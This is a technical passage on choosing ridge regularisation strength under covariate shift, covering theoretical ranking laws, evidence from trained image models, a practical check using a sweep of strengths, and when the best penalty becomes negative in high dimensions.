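Here "j ∈ P" means the $d_P$ directions in which the training inputs vary. κ is the plain average of the test variances over those directions. γ is the average weighted by the squared coefficients, so it is larger than κ if Q gives more weight to directions where the signal is strong. μ compares the whole signal on Q with the part the model could have learned from P. It equals 1 if Q has no signal in unseen directions and is larger otherwise.

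The shift is task-independent if κ = γ. It is harder than a task-independent shift if κ/γ > 1, since the model then depends more on coefficients it learned poorly, and easier if κ/γ < 1.

In the earlier example with uncorrelated features of equal training variance, the ratio κ/γ equals the best λ on Q divided by the best λ on P. For the rent model, this ratio is 40.5 in the tower district and 0.51 in the house district.

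### Squared error ranks correctly only when κ = γ

Write S for the variance of the true signal on P, and N for the error that the noise cg adds on P. Leaving out label noise, the two risks are

$$R_P=(1-a)^2S+N,$$

$$R_Q=\gamma(1-a)^2S+\kappa N+\gamma(\mu-1)S .$$

The last term is the cost of directions that the model never saw. It doesn't depend on λ, so it raises the risk on Q without affecting the ranking. If κ = γ, the equations combine into the linear law

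$$R_Q=\gamma R_P+\gamma(\mu-1)S .$$

LeJeune and colleagues prove that for squared error, κ = γ is necessary as well as sufficient. Without it, no single increasing relation holds for every loss, sample size, noise level and λ, because two models with equal risk on P can contain different amounts of noise.

When only λ is swept, in-distribution validation errs in the same direction as in the earlier example. On Q, shrinkage error is multiplied by γ and noise by κ, so validation chooses too small a λ when κ > γ and too large a λ when κ < γ.

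The size of the mistake follows from the risk formulas for uncorrelated features with training variance 1. If $\lambda_P$ is the best strength on P, using it on Q raises the excess risk above the best attainable by the fraction

$$\frac{(\kappa/\gamma-1)^2}{\kappa/\gamma}\cdot\frac{\lambda_P}{(1+\lambda_P)^2}.$$

| κ/γ | $\lambda_P$ = 0.01 | $\lambda_P$ = 0.1 | $\lambda_P$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
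| 2 or 1/2 | 0.5% | 4% | 12.5% |
| 4 or 1/4 | 2% | 19% | 56% |
| 10 or 1/10 | 8% | 67% | 203% |
| 40 or 1/40 | 37% | 314% | 951% |

The second factor is never larger than a quarter, so a shift that doubles or halves the best λ raises the error by at most 12.5%. Although the condition requires κ and γ to be exactly equal, moderate differences between them add little error in this example, especially when the training data are good enough that little shrinkage is needed. The tower district, where the error rose by 73%, is an extreme case.

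A practitioner can estimate κ from unlabelled inputs from Q. Estimating γ also requires the fitted coefficients, whose upward bias pulls the estimate towards κ. An estimated ratio far from 1 is therefore a good warning, but a ratio close to 1 is weak reassurance when the coefficients are mostly noise.

### Misclassification error tolerates a task-dependent shift

A linear classifier predicts a class from the sign of $x^\top\hat\beta$. Doubling every coefficient doesn't change that sign, so the shrinkage factor a matters only relative to the noise. This removes the trade-off that caused the problem with squared error.

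For Gaussian inputs, the true score $x^\top\beta$ and the fitted score $x^\top\hat\beta$ have opposite signs with probability arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation between them. Let $E_P$ and $E_Q$ be the misclassification errors on the two distributions. On P, the formula for scaled truth plus noise gives

$$\tan(\pi E_P)=\frac{\sqrt N}{a\sqrt S}.$$

If Q has no signal in unseen directions, the only change is that noise counts κ times and signal counts γ times:

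$$\tan(\pi E_Q)=\sqrt{\kappa/\gamma}\;\tan(\pi E_P).$$

The right-hand side always rises with $E_P$. With κ/γ = 5, an error of 5% on P becomes 10.8% on Q, and 10% becomes 20%. The shift doubles the errors but leaves their order alone, so the λ with the lowest error on P also has the lowest error on Q. For any μ, the law of LeJeune and colleagues is

$$\sec^2(\pi E_Q)=\mu+\frac{\kappa\mu}{\gamma}\tan^2(\pi E_P),$$

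where sec is 1/cos. Unseen directions put a floor under the error on Q. When μ = 8/7, a classifier with no errors on P still gets 11.5% of cases wrong on Q, whatever λ is. These errors, like the squared risks above, compare the model with the true score and not with noisy labels.

This result would be trivial for ridge regression on exactly uncorrelated features of equal variance, because every λ shrinks all the coefficients by the same factor and produces the same classifier. The theorem covers the case where there are about as many features as examples. Chance correlations in the training set then make the shrinkage uneven, so λ affects the predicted classes.

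### Unequal variances in the training data

Both laws assume that the training inputs vary equally in all the directions they cover, which real features seldom do. LeJeune and colleagues give general conditions without this assumption, but admit that they are hard to interpret. When the covariances of P and Q share their eigenvectors, the condition for squared error applies to groups of directions with equal training variance. The average test variance must be the same multiple of the training variance in every group, both as a plain average and when weighted by the squared coefficients. The condition for misclassification error is looser but still restrictive.

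Few real shifts are likely to stretch all groups equally. In the earlier example with two minima, halving one feature's variance breaks the condition, and the best λ then jumps.

But a practitioner needs only the best strength, not the whole ranking. Suppose two uncorrelated features both have a coefficient of 1, with variances of 1 and 0.01 on P and the reverse on Q. Let the ratio of noise variance to sample size be 0.01. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 increases the excess risk on P from 0.020 to 0.025 and reduces it on Q from 1.00 to 0.83. P and Q therefore rank these two strengths differently, but λ = 0.01 is best on both because the coefficients are equal. In-distribution validation would find the best value here, but it could mislead someone choosing between two values far from it.

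*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) compares the two optima directly in a different model. The model passes the inputs through a layer of fixed random weights and a nonlinear function, then fits ridge regression on the resulting random features. The true coefficients are random and isotropic (no direction is favoured), and there are twice as many training examples as input dimensions.

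Here, a hard shift is one that puts more weight on directions that the model learns poorly. When the model has fewer random features than examples, the best penalty under a hard shift is much larger than the best penalty on P. With more random features than examples, the two best penalties are close. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that they coincide in the limit of infinitely many random features if the shift keeps the overall scale of the inputs. In-distribution tuning of this type of model is therefore safest when the model is very wide.

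The same paper contains an exact linear law relating the risks of models with different numbers of random features, all fitted without a penalty and all with more random features than examples. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) shows that a ridge penalty breaks the exact line, and gives a bound on the deviation that vanishes as the penalty goes to zero. The law therefore helps in comparing model sizes at a small fixed λ, but it does not rank different values of λ, so it does not support tuning λ on P.

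### Simulations and trained networks

The simulated ridge regressions of LeJeune and colleagues, described earlier, used 1,000 examples and 800 features. The training inputs covered 90% of the directions, the test inputs covered 80%, and both covered 70%. The test variance was twice the training variance. For these values, the theory predicts the line $R_Q = 1.56R_P + 0.2$, and the points followed it.

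The classification simulations set κ to five times γ and made each training label correct with probability 0.8. Ridge and logistic regression on these labels, and ridge regression on noiseless numerical labels, all followed the same predicted curve. This is good evidence that the limit describes data of moderate size, but the simulations satisfied the theorem's assumptions by design, so they provide no evidence about real data.

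Their first real-data test used 13 object detectors from six families, all trained on COCO 2017, a large set of labelled photographs. They measured the squared error in the predicted coordinates of boxes around people, on COCO's validation images and on VOC 2012, a separate collection. Every model did worse on VOC, and when the two errors were plotted against each other, the models fell roughly on a line.

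To see whether a change of subspace could explain this, they examined 512 features from the last layers of one detector, YOLOv5. In each data set, the top 100 principal components explained about 96% of the variance. The two sets of components had a similarity of 0.855, where identical subspaces would score 1 and two random 100-dimensional subspaces of the same space would score about 0.44. The overlap is therefore substantial but far from complete.

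However, the detectors differed in architecture, not in λ. Each family also has its own features, while the theorem compares models that share the same features. The result is consistent with the theory but does not show whether validation on COCO would pick the right penalty for VOC.

The second test comes closer because it varied the amount of training within each network. LeJeune and colleagues trained each of seven image classifiers eight times to tell even from odd digits on MNIST, then tested them on ARDIS, a set of digits from Swedish church records. They recorded ARDIS accuracy when MNIST validation accuracy first reached 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and again after 20 passes through the data.

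The predicted curve fitted six of the seven networks well, but LeJeune and colleagues chose μ and κ/γ separately for each network to get the best fit, and two free parameters can match a short, smooth curve quite easily. The exception, ResNet50, is more informative. Accuracy on ARDIS tended to dip when accuracy on MNIST was near 90%, and the dip was worst for ResNet50. Anyone choosing between checkpoints around the dip by their MNIST accuracy would have picked the one that was less accurate on ARDIS. LeJeune and colleagues suspect that the networks' features changed during training, which would put successive checkpoints on different curves.

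### Metrics, penalties and noise that break the ranking

The validation metric is easy to get wrong because the usual losses for training linear classifiers, logistic and hinge loss, are also natural choices for validation. Both depend on the size of the score as well as its sign. LeJeune and colleagues simulated a million pairs of true and fitted scores with κ = γ = 1 and μ = 1.2, held the noise fixed, and increased a. The misclassification errors on P and Q rose and fell together, but the logistic losses on P and Q did not, and neither did the hinge losses, even though the shift was task-independent.

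The cause is overconfidence. With μ = 1.2, about 13% of predictions on Q are wrong even when the model makes no errors on P. Larger coefficients make every prediction more confident. This lowers the loss on P, where mistakes are disappearing, but raises it on Q, where each remaining mistake adds a larger loss. A weaker penalty gives larger coefficients, so tuning on log loss can favour too small a λ.

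LeJeune and colleagues therefore recommend misclassification error for validation. It is noisier, with a standard error of about one percentage point for 1,000 held-out examples and an error rate of 10%. Running the sweep with both metrics is a sensible check. If log loss selects a much weaker penalty than misclassification error does, and the two penalties classify about equally well on P, the stronger one is the safer choice. This applies only when the model just has to assign classes, because misclassification error does not measure whether predicted probabilities are right on Q.

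Changing the penalty can also break the ranking. The ℓ1 penalty, the sum of the absolute coefficients, shrinks strong coefficients and sets weak ones to zero, so the fitted coefficients are no longer the true coefficients multiplied by a single factor. LeJeune and colleagues show that their relations still hold for ℓ1 and similar penalties if κ = γ. If the shift is task-dependent, the guarantee no longer holds, even for misclassification error. Increasing the ℓ1 penalty removes features with weak coefficients first. If performance on Q depends mostly on those features, removing them hurts it but barely changes validation error on P. Someone using this penalty can list the features that the chosen λ removes and check, on unlabelled inputs from Q, whether they vary more there than in the training data.

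Noise in the inputs, as opposed to the labels, causes a further failure. In denoising, the model receives a signal plus noise and has to recover the signal. Suppose the signal lies in one subspace on P and in another of the same dimension on Q, with the same noise variance σ² in every direction. Let q be the average squared cosine of the angles between the subspaces, so q = 1 means they coincide. With unlimited training data, the fitted model projects the input onto the training subspace and multiplies it by a = 1/(1 + σ² + λ). The formula of LeJeune and colleagues for the risk on Q then becomes

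$$R_Q=1-2qa+(q+\sigma^2)a^2 ,$$

which is lowest at λ = σ²(1/q − 1), while the best λ on P is zero. The projection lets through as much noise on Q as on P but less of the signal, so stronger shrinkage pays. With q = 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the best λ on Q is 1, and using λ = 0 costs 5%. When the signal is 100 times stronger than the noise, the best λ is 0.01 and the cost is negligible. LeJeune and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations: the relation between the two risks was strongly curved at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and almost straight at 100. They prove a similar result for compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from a small number of random measurements. So in-distribution tuning deserves less trust when the sensors are noisy and the signals in use will be of a different kind.

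The laws are exact only in the limit. In the simulations with 800 features, individual sweeps contained short stretches where one risk rose as the other fell, so small differences between neighbouring strengths carry little information about Q. Repeating the sweep on several random splits shows which differences are stable, and values of λ that change order between splits are best treated as tied.

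### Gaussian inputs, fixed features and stable labels

The proof assumes Gaussian inputs twice, for the scaled-truth-plus-noise form and for the arccosine formula. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) proves that when the inputs in each class are mixtures of non-Gaussian factors, the performance of regularised classifiers can depend on more than the means and covariances. This doesn't show that the ranking fails on such data, but κ, γ and μ summarise only covariances and coefficients, so they may omit something that affects the ranking. The risk is smaller for squared error, because if the true relation is linear, the squared error of a fixed linear model depends only on the means and covariances of the inputs.

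The assumption of fixed features is a greater limitation. The theorem describes a single linear layer with a ridge penalty, and its closest practical counterpart is a linear classifier on top of a frozen pretrained network. If weight decay acts on the whole network, changing λ also changes the features, and with them κ, γ and μ. Each strength may then lie on a different curve, which is how LeJeune and colleagues explain the dip on ARDIS. Validation on P may still rank the strengths correctly, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

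All these results also assume that the relation between input and label stays the same. Lee and colleagues fitted random-feature models without a penalty to three pairs of real data sets. The risks had no clear linear relation, especially on Tiny ImageNet, where the test images were artificially corrupted, and on Camelyon17, where the training and test tissue images came from different hospitals. They attribute this to a change in the relation between input and label. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), a study of random-feature models for financial forecasting, argues that such changes are at least as important to study as covariate shift, and cites work suggesting that they may be more common in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders. The checks on κ and γ cannot detect such changes because they use no labels from Q.

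## What trained models show about that ranking

Researchers have compared in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy for thousands of trained models, and on many data sets the two rise together, closely following a line. Most of these comparisons are between different models, but someone setting λ compares versions of one model, whose accuracies may differ by a percentage point or less. The published lines are much weaker evidence about differences that small.

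### The line across models

In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, following the original procedures as closely as possible. A standard network was 8 to 9 percentage points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 images. But across models, old and new accuracies were almost perfectly linearly related, so a model that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones.

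Miller, Taori and colleagues extended this in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) to larger shifts and about 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and ridge classifiers on raw pixels to deep networks. Before fitting a line, they rescaled both accuracies with the probit transform, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, so a gain from 97% to 98% counts about seven times as much as one from 50% to 51%. The probit also suits the theory, because when Q has no signal in unseen directions, the misclassification law of LeJeune and colleagues becomes a straight line under an almost identical transform.

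The table gives R², the share of the variance in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line explains. For the camera-trap photos, an F1 score averaged over species replaces accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, similar classes but images from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
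| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-collected test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photos | New cameras, pretrained networks | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photos | New cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue images from three hospitals (Camelyon17) | A fourth hospital | 0.40 |

### Whether λ moves a model along the line

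Different architectures could fall on a line even if changing λ moved a model off it, so Miller and colleagues varied hyperparameters within three families of CIFAR-10 models. For a ridge classifier on pixels, they varied only the penalty, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{10}$. For a random-feature model, they varied the penalty and the number of features, and for a residual network, they varied the depth, learning rate, momentum and weight decay. The models stayed on the original line, with an R² of 0.99.

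Only the ridge sweep isolates regularisation, and that R² was computed over its points together with those of the other two families. A pooled R² can be high even when the ranking reverses within every family. Suppose three families have accuracies near 40%, 80% and 95%, and each is trained at two strengths. In every family, the strength that scores 0.06 higher on P on the probit scale scores 0.06 lower on Q. In accuracy, that is a gain on P of 2.3, 1.7 and 0.6 percentage points respectively, and a similar loss on Q. In-distribution validation would select the worse strength for Q in all three families, yet the R² over all six models is still 0.994.

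The fit also looks good partly because the sweep is so wide. A strong enough penalty makes a model perform poorly on any data, so a sweep over 16 orders of magnitude includes many models that do badly on both distributions. Their points follow a rising line regardless of what happens near the optimum, the only region that matters for tuning.

The camera-trap data show the effect of weight decay more directly, because Miller and colleagues separated the models by weight decay. Fine-tuned networks with a decay of 0.001 or 0.01 tended to lie above the line for networks with none, meaning they did better on new cameras at the same in-distribution score. However, the models with the best scores on both distributions used no weight decay, so choosing the best in-distribution model would still have worked. For networks trained from scratch, the measurement error was too large to tell whether weight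 decay mattered.

These experiments support in-distribution tuning as a default for shifts like a re-collected test set. They rule out large reversals in the ranking over a wide range of λ, but they don't establish which of two neighbouring strengths is better.

### Noise, hospitals and leaky splits

Gaussian noise is one of the simplest changes to an image, but it weakened the linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original images and their accuracy on the changed ones. Miller and colleagues traced this to the noise's covariance. When they added noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, instead of independent noise with equal variance on every pixel, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

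Their explanation involves the penalty directly. Take two equally common classes whose means are $+m$ and $-m$, and let feature j have variance $v_j$ within each class, uncorrelated with the others. With unlimited training data, ridge regression on labels of ±1 gives coefficients proportional to

$$\frac{m_j}{v_j+\lambda}.$$

If every test feature has extra noise of variance s, the most accurate linear classifier has coefficients proportional to $m_j/(v_j+s)$. The best λ is therefore s for the noisy data and zero for P.

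Suppose one feature has $m=1$ and $v=1$, and another has $m=0.2$ and $v=0.01$. Without a penalty, the second feature's coefficient is 20 times the first's, because the second feature is very reliable in training. Adding noise with $s=1$ makes the second feature almost useless.

| λ | Accuracy on P | Accuracy on noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 59.8% |
| 1 | 86.0% | 76.9% |

Miller and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 500 features. The ridge and logistic models that did well on the noisy data had stronger squared penalties, while logistic models with an ℓ1 penalty did not do well. Practitioners who expect noisier sensors in deployment can therefore add realistic noise to their validation inputs before tuning λ.

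The failure was different on the hospital data, where models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs left R² at 0.39, so random variation between runs was not the main cause. When Miller and colleagues instead stopped each run at its best in-distribution validation score and then averaged, R² rose to 0.77. Varying the colours of the training images to imitate differences in staining also raised R² to 0.77, and to 0.95 with averaging.

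This may be partly because the 85,054 test images come from only ten slides, so many are near copies of each other. Miller and colleagues imitated this by building CIFAR test sets from altered copies of a few photographs. The linear fit was very poor with very few distinct photographs and improved substantially with more. The ranking can therefore appear to fail because there are too few independent test cases, even when there are many images.

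Near copies cause a different problem when they fall on both sides of the training split. An earlier version of the camera-trap data assigned photographs at random to the training and in-distribution test sets, although cameras often take several in a burst. Fine-tuned networks had almost the same in-distribution scores but widely different scores on new cameras. A network can score well on this kind of validation set by memorising particular scenes, so tuning on it is likely to favour too small a λ. Each burst or day of photographs should be kept on one side of the split before tuning λ.

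### Equal validation error, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from P but behave differently elsewhere. This is a problem for tuning even when the ranking does not reverse. It can arise when two separate ranges of λ do equally well, as in the CIFAR-10 networks of Yilmaz and Heckel, or when validation error is flat around its minimum.

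Miller and colleagues reviewed the image experiments of D'Amour and colleagues and found the evidence mixed. Models with similar ImageNet accuracy varied on some artificial corruptions, but their accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied poses and scenes, remained broadly predictable. There was evidence of underspecification on eye images. On skin images, tests for variation in four domains gave p-values of 0.54, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.03. A simple correction for four tests raises the smallest to 0.12, so the skin data alone are weak evidence of variation.

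The two bodies of work are compatible, because they mostly describe different shifts. They also differ in scale. Models ranging from 20% to 95% accuracy can fall along a line even if there are large relative differences among the few at the top, which are the ones a practitioner chooses between.

### Label noise can reverse the line

Teney and colleagues found that the positive relation holds for most data sets and configurations but not all. They also gave a linear example in which adding spurious features affects the two risks differently. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the relation can turn negative when the training data contains wrong labels, the model fits them exactly, and many features are irrelevant to the task.

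The first experiment used MNIST digits, labelled by whether the digit is below 5 and coloured so that colour partly predicts the label. The researchers corrupted some labels and trained a small network until it made no training errors. The out-of-distribution test set had clean labels and a weaker link between colour and label. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together when there was little label noise, but with more noise, one fell as the other rose.

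The second experiment comes closer to a λ sweep. Sanyal and colleagues made the region predictive of the label in a set of satellite images, then fine-tuned more than 400 networks on them, varying architecture, width, learning rate and weight decay.

| Training labels | Fit to the training set | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Exact | Positive |
| Corrupted with probability 0.5 | Exact | Negative |
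| Corrupted with probability 0.5 | Not exact | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

The last group contains runs with early stopping, stronger regularisation or narrower networks. The relation stayed positive with clean labels, so spurious features alone did not reverse it.

Sanyal and colleagues argue that to memorise a wrong label, a model has to put weight on irrelevant features that happen to single out that example, because the relevant features point to the right label. Each weight may be small and do little harm on P. But if a shift moves many of those features in directions that lower the correct score, the harm grows in proportion to their number, while random fluctuations grow only with its square root, too slowly to offset the harm. They prove a lower bound on out-of-distribution error that rises towards 100% as the model uses more irrelevant features.

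In the linear simulations with noisy labels, a larger training set raised accuracy on P but lowered it on Q, because it contained more wrong labels to memorise. This does not contradict the claim about data for ridge regression, which assumes that λ is retuned for Q each time, whereas the simulated models had to fit every label.

The satellite experiment suggests using enough regularisation to stop the model from fitting labels that are known to be wrong. It does not show how large λ should be, because each group mixes architectures and learning rates, and sweeping λ for a single network would move it from one group to the other. To check whether a model has fitted wrong labels, a practitioner can relabel a small random sample of the training set by hand. If the model at the selected λ reproduces most of the mistakes in the original labels, its validation accuracy is a poor guide to Q, and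 larger values of λ are worth testing on shifted data.

### Testing the ranking on one's own sweep

Published lines rarely isolate λ, so the most useful evidence comes from training the model in question at several values of λ and testing it on whatever labelled, shifted data are available, such as an older batch, another site or a small sample from Q. Only λ and the random seed should vary. About eight values around the in-distribution optimum, with five seeds each, are a reasonable start.

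One way to check the ranking claim is to plot error on the training distribution P on the horizontal axis and error on the shifted distribution Q on the vertical axis, then join the seed averages in order of λ. If the claim holds, the path runs down to the optimum and back up along the same curve. If it fails, the path usually opens into a loop, because two strengths on either side of the optimum have equal error on P but different errors on Q. In the rent example, λ = 0 and λ = 0.0404 both give an excess risk of 0.0200 on P. In the tower district they give 0.0401 and 0.0371, so the branch with the stronger penalty is better there.

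| Path of the averages | What to do |
|---|---|
| Down and back along one curve | Tune on in-distribution data |
| A loop, but both errors are lowest at about the same λ | Use the in-distribution optimum, but don't rely on in-distribution error to compare strengths far from it |
| Error on shifted data is lowest at a clearly different λ | Do not tune on in-distribution data |
| Nearly vertical: equal error on P, different errors on shifted data | Do not tune on in-distribution data |
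| No stable path, because seeds differ more than strengths do | Run more seeds before drawing any conclusion about λ |

To judge whether the results are "clearly different", we can subtract the error on shifted data at the best rival strength from the error at the in-distribution optimum, separately for each seed. With five seeds, an average difference of more than about 2.8 standard errors is unlikely to be chance. If it is also large enough to matter in use, it rules out in-distribution tuning for this shift. The rival should be chosen on one half of the shifted data and compared on the other half, since the lowest of eight noisy errors looks better than it is.

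The size of the shifted sample limits how small a difference between models this comparison can detect. If two models are tested on 2,000 independent examples and exactly one of them is right on 5% of those examples, the standard error of their difference in accuracy is 0.5 percentage points. When examples are clustered, such as images from the same slide or camera, the number of clusters matters more than the number of examples, and no cluster should appear in both halves of the sample.

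The plot should use the error that matters in deployment. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) had a correlation of −0.94 with in-distribution classification performance across training checkpoints. Out-of-distribution, the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. The checkpoints differed in training time, not λ, but the disagreement between log loss and accuracy matches the simulations of LeJeune and colleagues.

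A weaker check needs no labels from Q. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) examines how often pairs of networks make the same prediction, and finds that agreement on one distribution can be linearly related to agreement on the other, much as accuracy can. If agreement between seeds on Q does not change with agreement on P as λ varies, that is a reason to distrust in-distribution tuning. A good linear fit is weaker evidence in favour of such tuning, because networks that all rely on the same spurious feature agree even when they are wrong.

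Passing the test on one shifted data set is evidence only about similar shifts. With two such sets, a practitioner can use the method from *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), which studies language models on sentence-pair tasks. It predicts each out-of-distribution score from the in-distribution score, then correlates the residuals between the two sets. In a λ sweep, a strong positive correlation means that strengths which beat their prediction on one set tend to beat it on the other, so either set helps in choosing λ for the other. If the correlation is near zero, a strength chosen on one set has no particular advantage on the other beyond what its in-distribution score predicts.

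The shifted data should also include the change the practitioner is worried about. For a tissue classifier that may rely on one hospital's staining, the sweep needs slides with different staining. Slides with the same staining could give a good line whether or not the model relies on that staining.

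## Changes in the inputs alone: high-dimensional ridge regression and negative penalties

In the examples solved by hand above, only λ shrank the coefficients. When a model has more features than training examples, ridge regression shrinks them even at λ = 0. The best λ then supplies the difference between the amount of shrinkage that is best for Q and this built-in shrinkage, so it can be negative. Patil and colleagues work out when the best λ is negative under changes in the covariance of the inputs and in the coefficients.

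### Shrinkage without a penalty

Let d be the number of features and n the number of examples, so that the aspect ratio is φ = d/n, and let the training inputs have variance $s_j$ along direction j. When d and n are both large, a ridge fit with penalty λ shrinks the coefficients, on average, as much as a fit to unlimited data with a different penalty μ. It multiplies coefficient j by $s_j/(s_j+\mu)$, where μ solves

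$$\mu=\lambda+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\mu\,s_j}{s_j+\mu}.$$

(From here on, μ is this effective penalty, not LeJeune and colleagues' ratio for unseen directions.) The sum is the implicit regularisation, which comes from the data rather than the practitioner.

If every variance is 1 and λ = 0, then μ is 0 when φ ≤ 1 and φ − 1 when φ > 1. With twice as many features as examples, μ is therefore 1, and the fit halves every coefficient on average. This happens because the training inputs span only n of the d directions. Among the coefficient vectors that fit the data exactly, ridge regression at λ = 0 returns the shortest, which has no component in the other directions, so it keeps on average a fraction n/d of each true coefficient.

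Features with little variance have a similar effect. If $s_j$ is much smaller than μ, feature j adds about $s_j/n$ to μ, which is tiny for one feature but adds up over thousands. Suppose the letting agency has data on 1,000 flats, with ten measured properties that each have variance 1 and 10,000 word counts from the advertisements that each have variance 0.01. At λ = 0 the equation gives μ = 0.091. The fit attributes to the word counts part of the rent that the measured properties should explain, so it multiplies the coefficients of those properties by 0.92. Setting λ to −0.034 lowers μ to 0.05 and raises the multiplier to 0.95.

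### The risk formula, term by term

Whether that correction is worth making depends on how much noise it adds. Let $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$ be the covariance matrices of the inputs, β and β₀ the best linear coefficients on P and Q, and σ² and $\sigma_Q^2$ the noise variances. Write $h=\mu(\Sigma_P+\mu I)^{-1}\beta$ for the part of the true coefficients that shrinkage removes. The risk on Q in the formula of Patil and colleagues is the sum of four terms:

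| Term | Formula | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | $h^\top\Sigma_Q h+v\,h^\top\Sigma_P h$ | Lost signal, first as a direct error on Q, then as extra noise in training |
| Variance | $\sigma^2 v$ | Noise in the training labels |
| Regression shift | $2h^\top\Sigma_Q(\beta_0-\beta)$ | Shrinkage that adds to a change in the coefficients or offsets it |
| Constant | $(\beta_0-\beta)^\top\Sigma_Q(\beta_0-\beta)+\sigma_Q^2$ | The change itself, and label noise on Q |

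The factor v measures how much of the training noise reaches predictions on Q. If $t_j$ is the variance of the test inputs along direction j of the training data, then

$$v=\frac{\frac1n\sum_j t_j s_j/(s_j+\mu)^2}{1-\frac1n\sum_j s_j^2/(s_j+\mu)^2}.$$

Raising λ raises μ, which lowers v and so reduces the variance but removes more of the signal.

The formula is exact in the limit where d and n grow in a fixed ratio. The inputs must be linear mixtures of independent variables with slightly more than four finite moments, but they need not be Gaussian. The relation between inputs and response can be nonlinear, because the formula counts whatever the best linear fit misses as noise.

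For the letting agency, suppose each measured property has a coefficient of 1 and the word counts have no effect on rent. In the new district, all advertisements follow one template, so the word counts hardly vary. The formula gives these values of the excess risk:

| Test data | Noise variance in training | λ = 0 | λ = −0.034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training district (P) | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.072 |
| Training district (P) | 1 | 0.197 | 0.434 |
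| District with template advertisements (Q) | 1 | 0.080 | 0.036 |

With noisy labels, the negative penalty more than doubles the error on P and more than halves it on Q. Most of the added noise ends up in the word-count coefficients, which do no harm on Q because the counts are constant there. Choosing between the two strengths by in-distribution validation would therefore rule out the negative penalty, even though it is better on Q.

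### A signal with no preferred direction

The agency's signal lies entirely in ten directions. If the coefficients are instead random, uncorrelated and equally large on average, covariate shift has no effect on the best λ. *Designing for Prediction* proved this for single left-out examples, as described earlier. Patil and colleagues prove it for any test covariance, and allow negative penalties in the search. Let α² be the expected sum of squared coefficients and SNR = α²/σ² the signal-to-noise ratio. For given training inputs, the slope of the expected risk on Q is

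$$2\,(\lambda\alpha^2-\phi\sigma^2)\times(\text{a positive number that depends on }Q),$$

so the minimum is at λ = φ/SNR on every Q. With 1,000 features, 500 examples and an SNR of 4, the best λ is 0.5 before and after any covariate shift. The practitioner can then tune by ordinary cross-validation on the training data, or by generalised cross-validation, a shortcut that estimates held-out error from a single fit.

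Q still determines how large the error is. At the best λ, the expected excess risk is the sum over directions of

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{d}\,t_j\,\frac{\mu}{s_j+\mu}.$$

The last fraction is the share of the signal in direction j that the model fails to learn. If Q has more variance in directions where $s_j$ is far below μ, retuning will not help, and the agency needs training data that vary in those directions.

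Patil and colleagues warn that such signals may be unrealistic. They also cite work showing that, without a shift, the rule φ/SNR holds with high probability for most directions a signal could take. But a real signal's direction need not be random. In many data sets, a few dominant directions carry most of the information about the label, and the rule may then fail.

### When covariate shift makes the best penalty negative

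For a fixed signal, Patil and colleagues prove three results about covariate shift, with the best linear coefficients unchanged:

1. With fewer features than examples, the best λ is never negative.
2. With more features than examples, it is never negative if the test inputs vary equally in every direction.
3. With more features than examples and equal variance in every direction of the training inputs, it is negative if Q gives enough extra weight to the signal.

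The first result follows from the risk formula. When φ is below 1, μ is zero at λ = 0, so the fit has no bias for a negative penalty to remove. Moving λ below zero creates bias in the opposite direction and adds variance.

The third result can be made precise with κ, the average test variance, and γ, the average weighted by the squared coefficients. If every training variance is 1, the excess risk on Q is

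$$\gamma\|\beta\|^2\left(\frac{\mu}{1+\mu}\right)^2+\kappa\,\frac{\phi}{(1+\mu)^2-\phi}\left[\sigma^2+\|\beta\|^2\left(\frac{\mu}{1+\mu}\right)^2\right].$$

This has the "scaled truth plus noise" form of LeJeune and colleagues, with both parts now explicit. Setting its slope to zero gives

$$\lambda_Q=\frac{\phi}{\mathrm{SNR}}-\left(\frac{\gamma}{\kappa}-1\right)\mu\left(1-\frac{\phi}{(1+\mu)^2}\right)^2,$$

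where SNR = ‖β‖²/σ² and μ is the effective penalty at $\lambda_Q$ itself. The first term is the best λ on P. The second lowers it if Q gives extra weight to the signal (γ > κ) and raises it if Q gives the signal less weight. With more features than examples, $\lambda_Q$ is negative exactly when

$$\frac{\gamma}{\kappa}-1>\frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}}\left(\frac{\phi}{\phi-1}\right)^3 .$$

The condition as printed in the paper divides the signal terms, but not the noise term, by the number of features. This is inconsistent with the paper's own risk formula, so the scaling is worth checking before using the condition.

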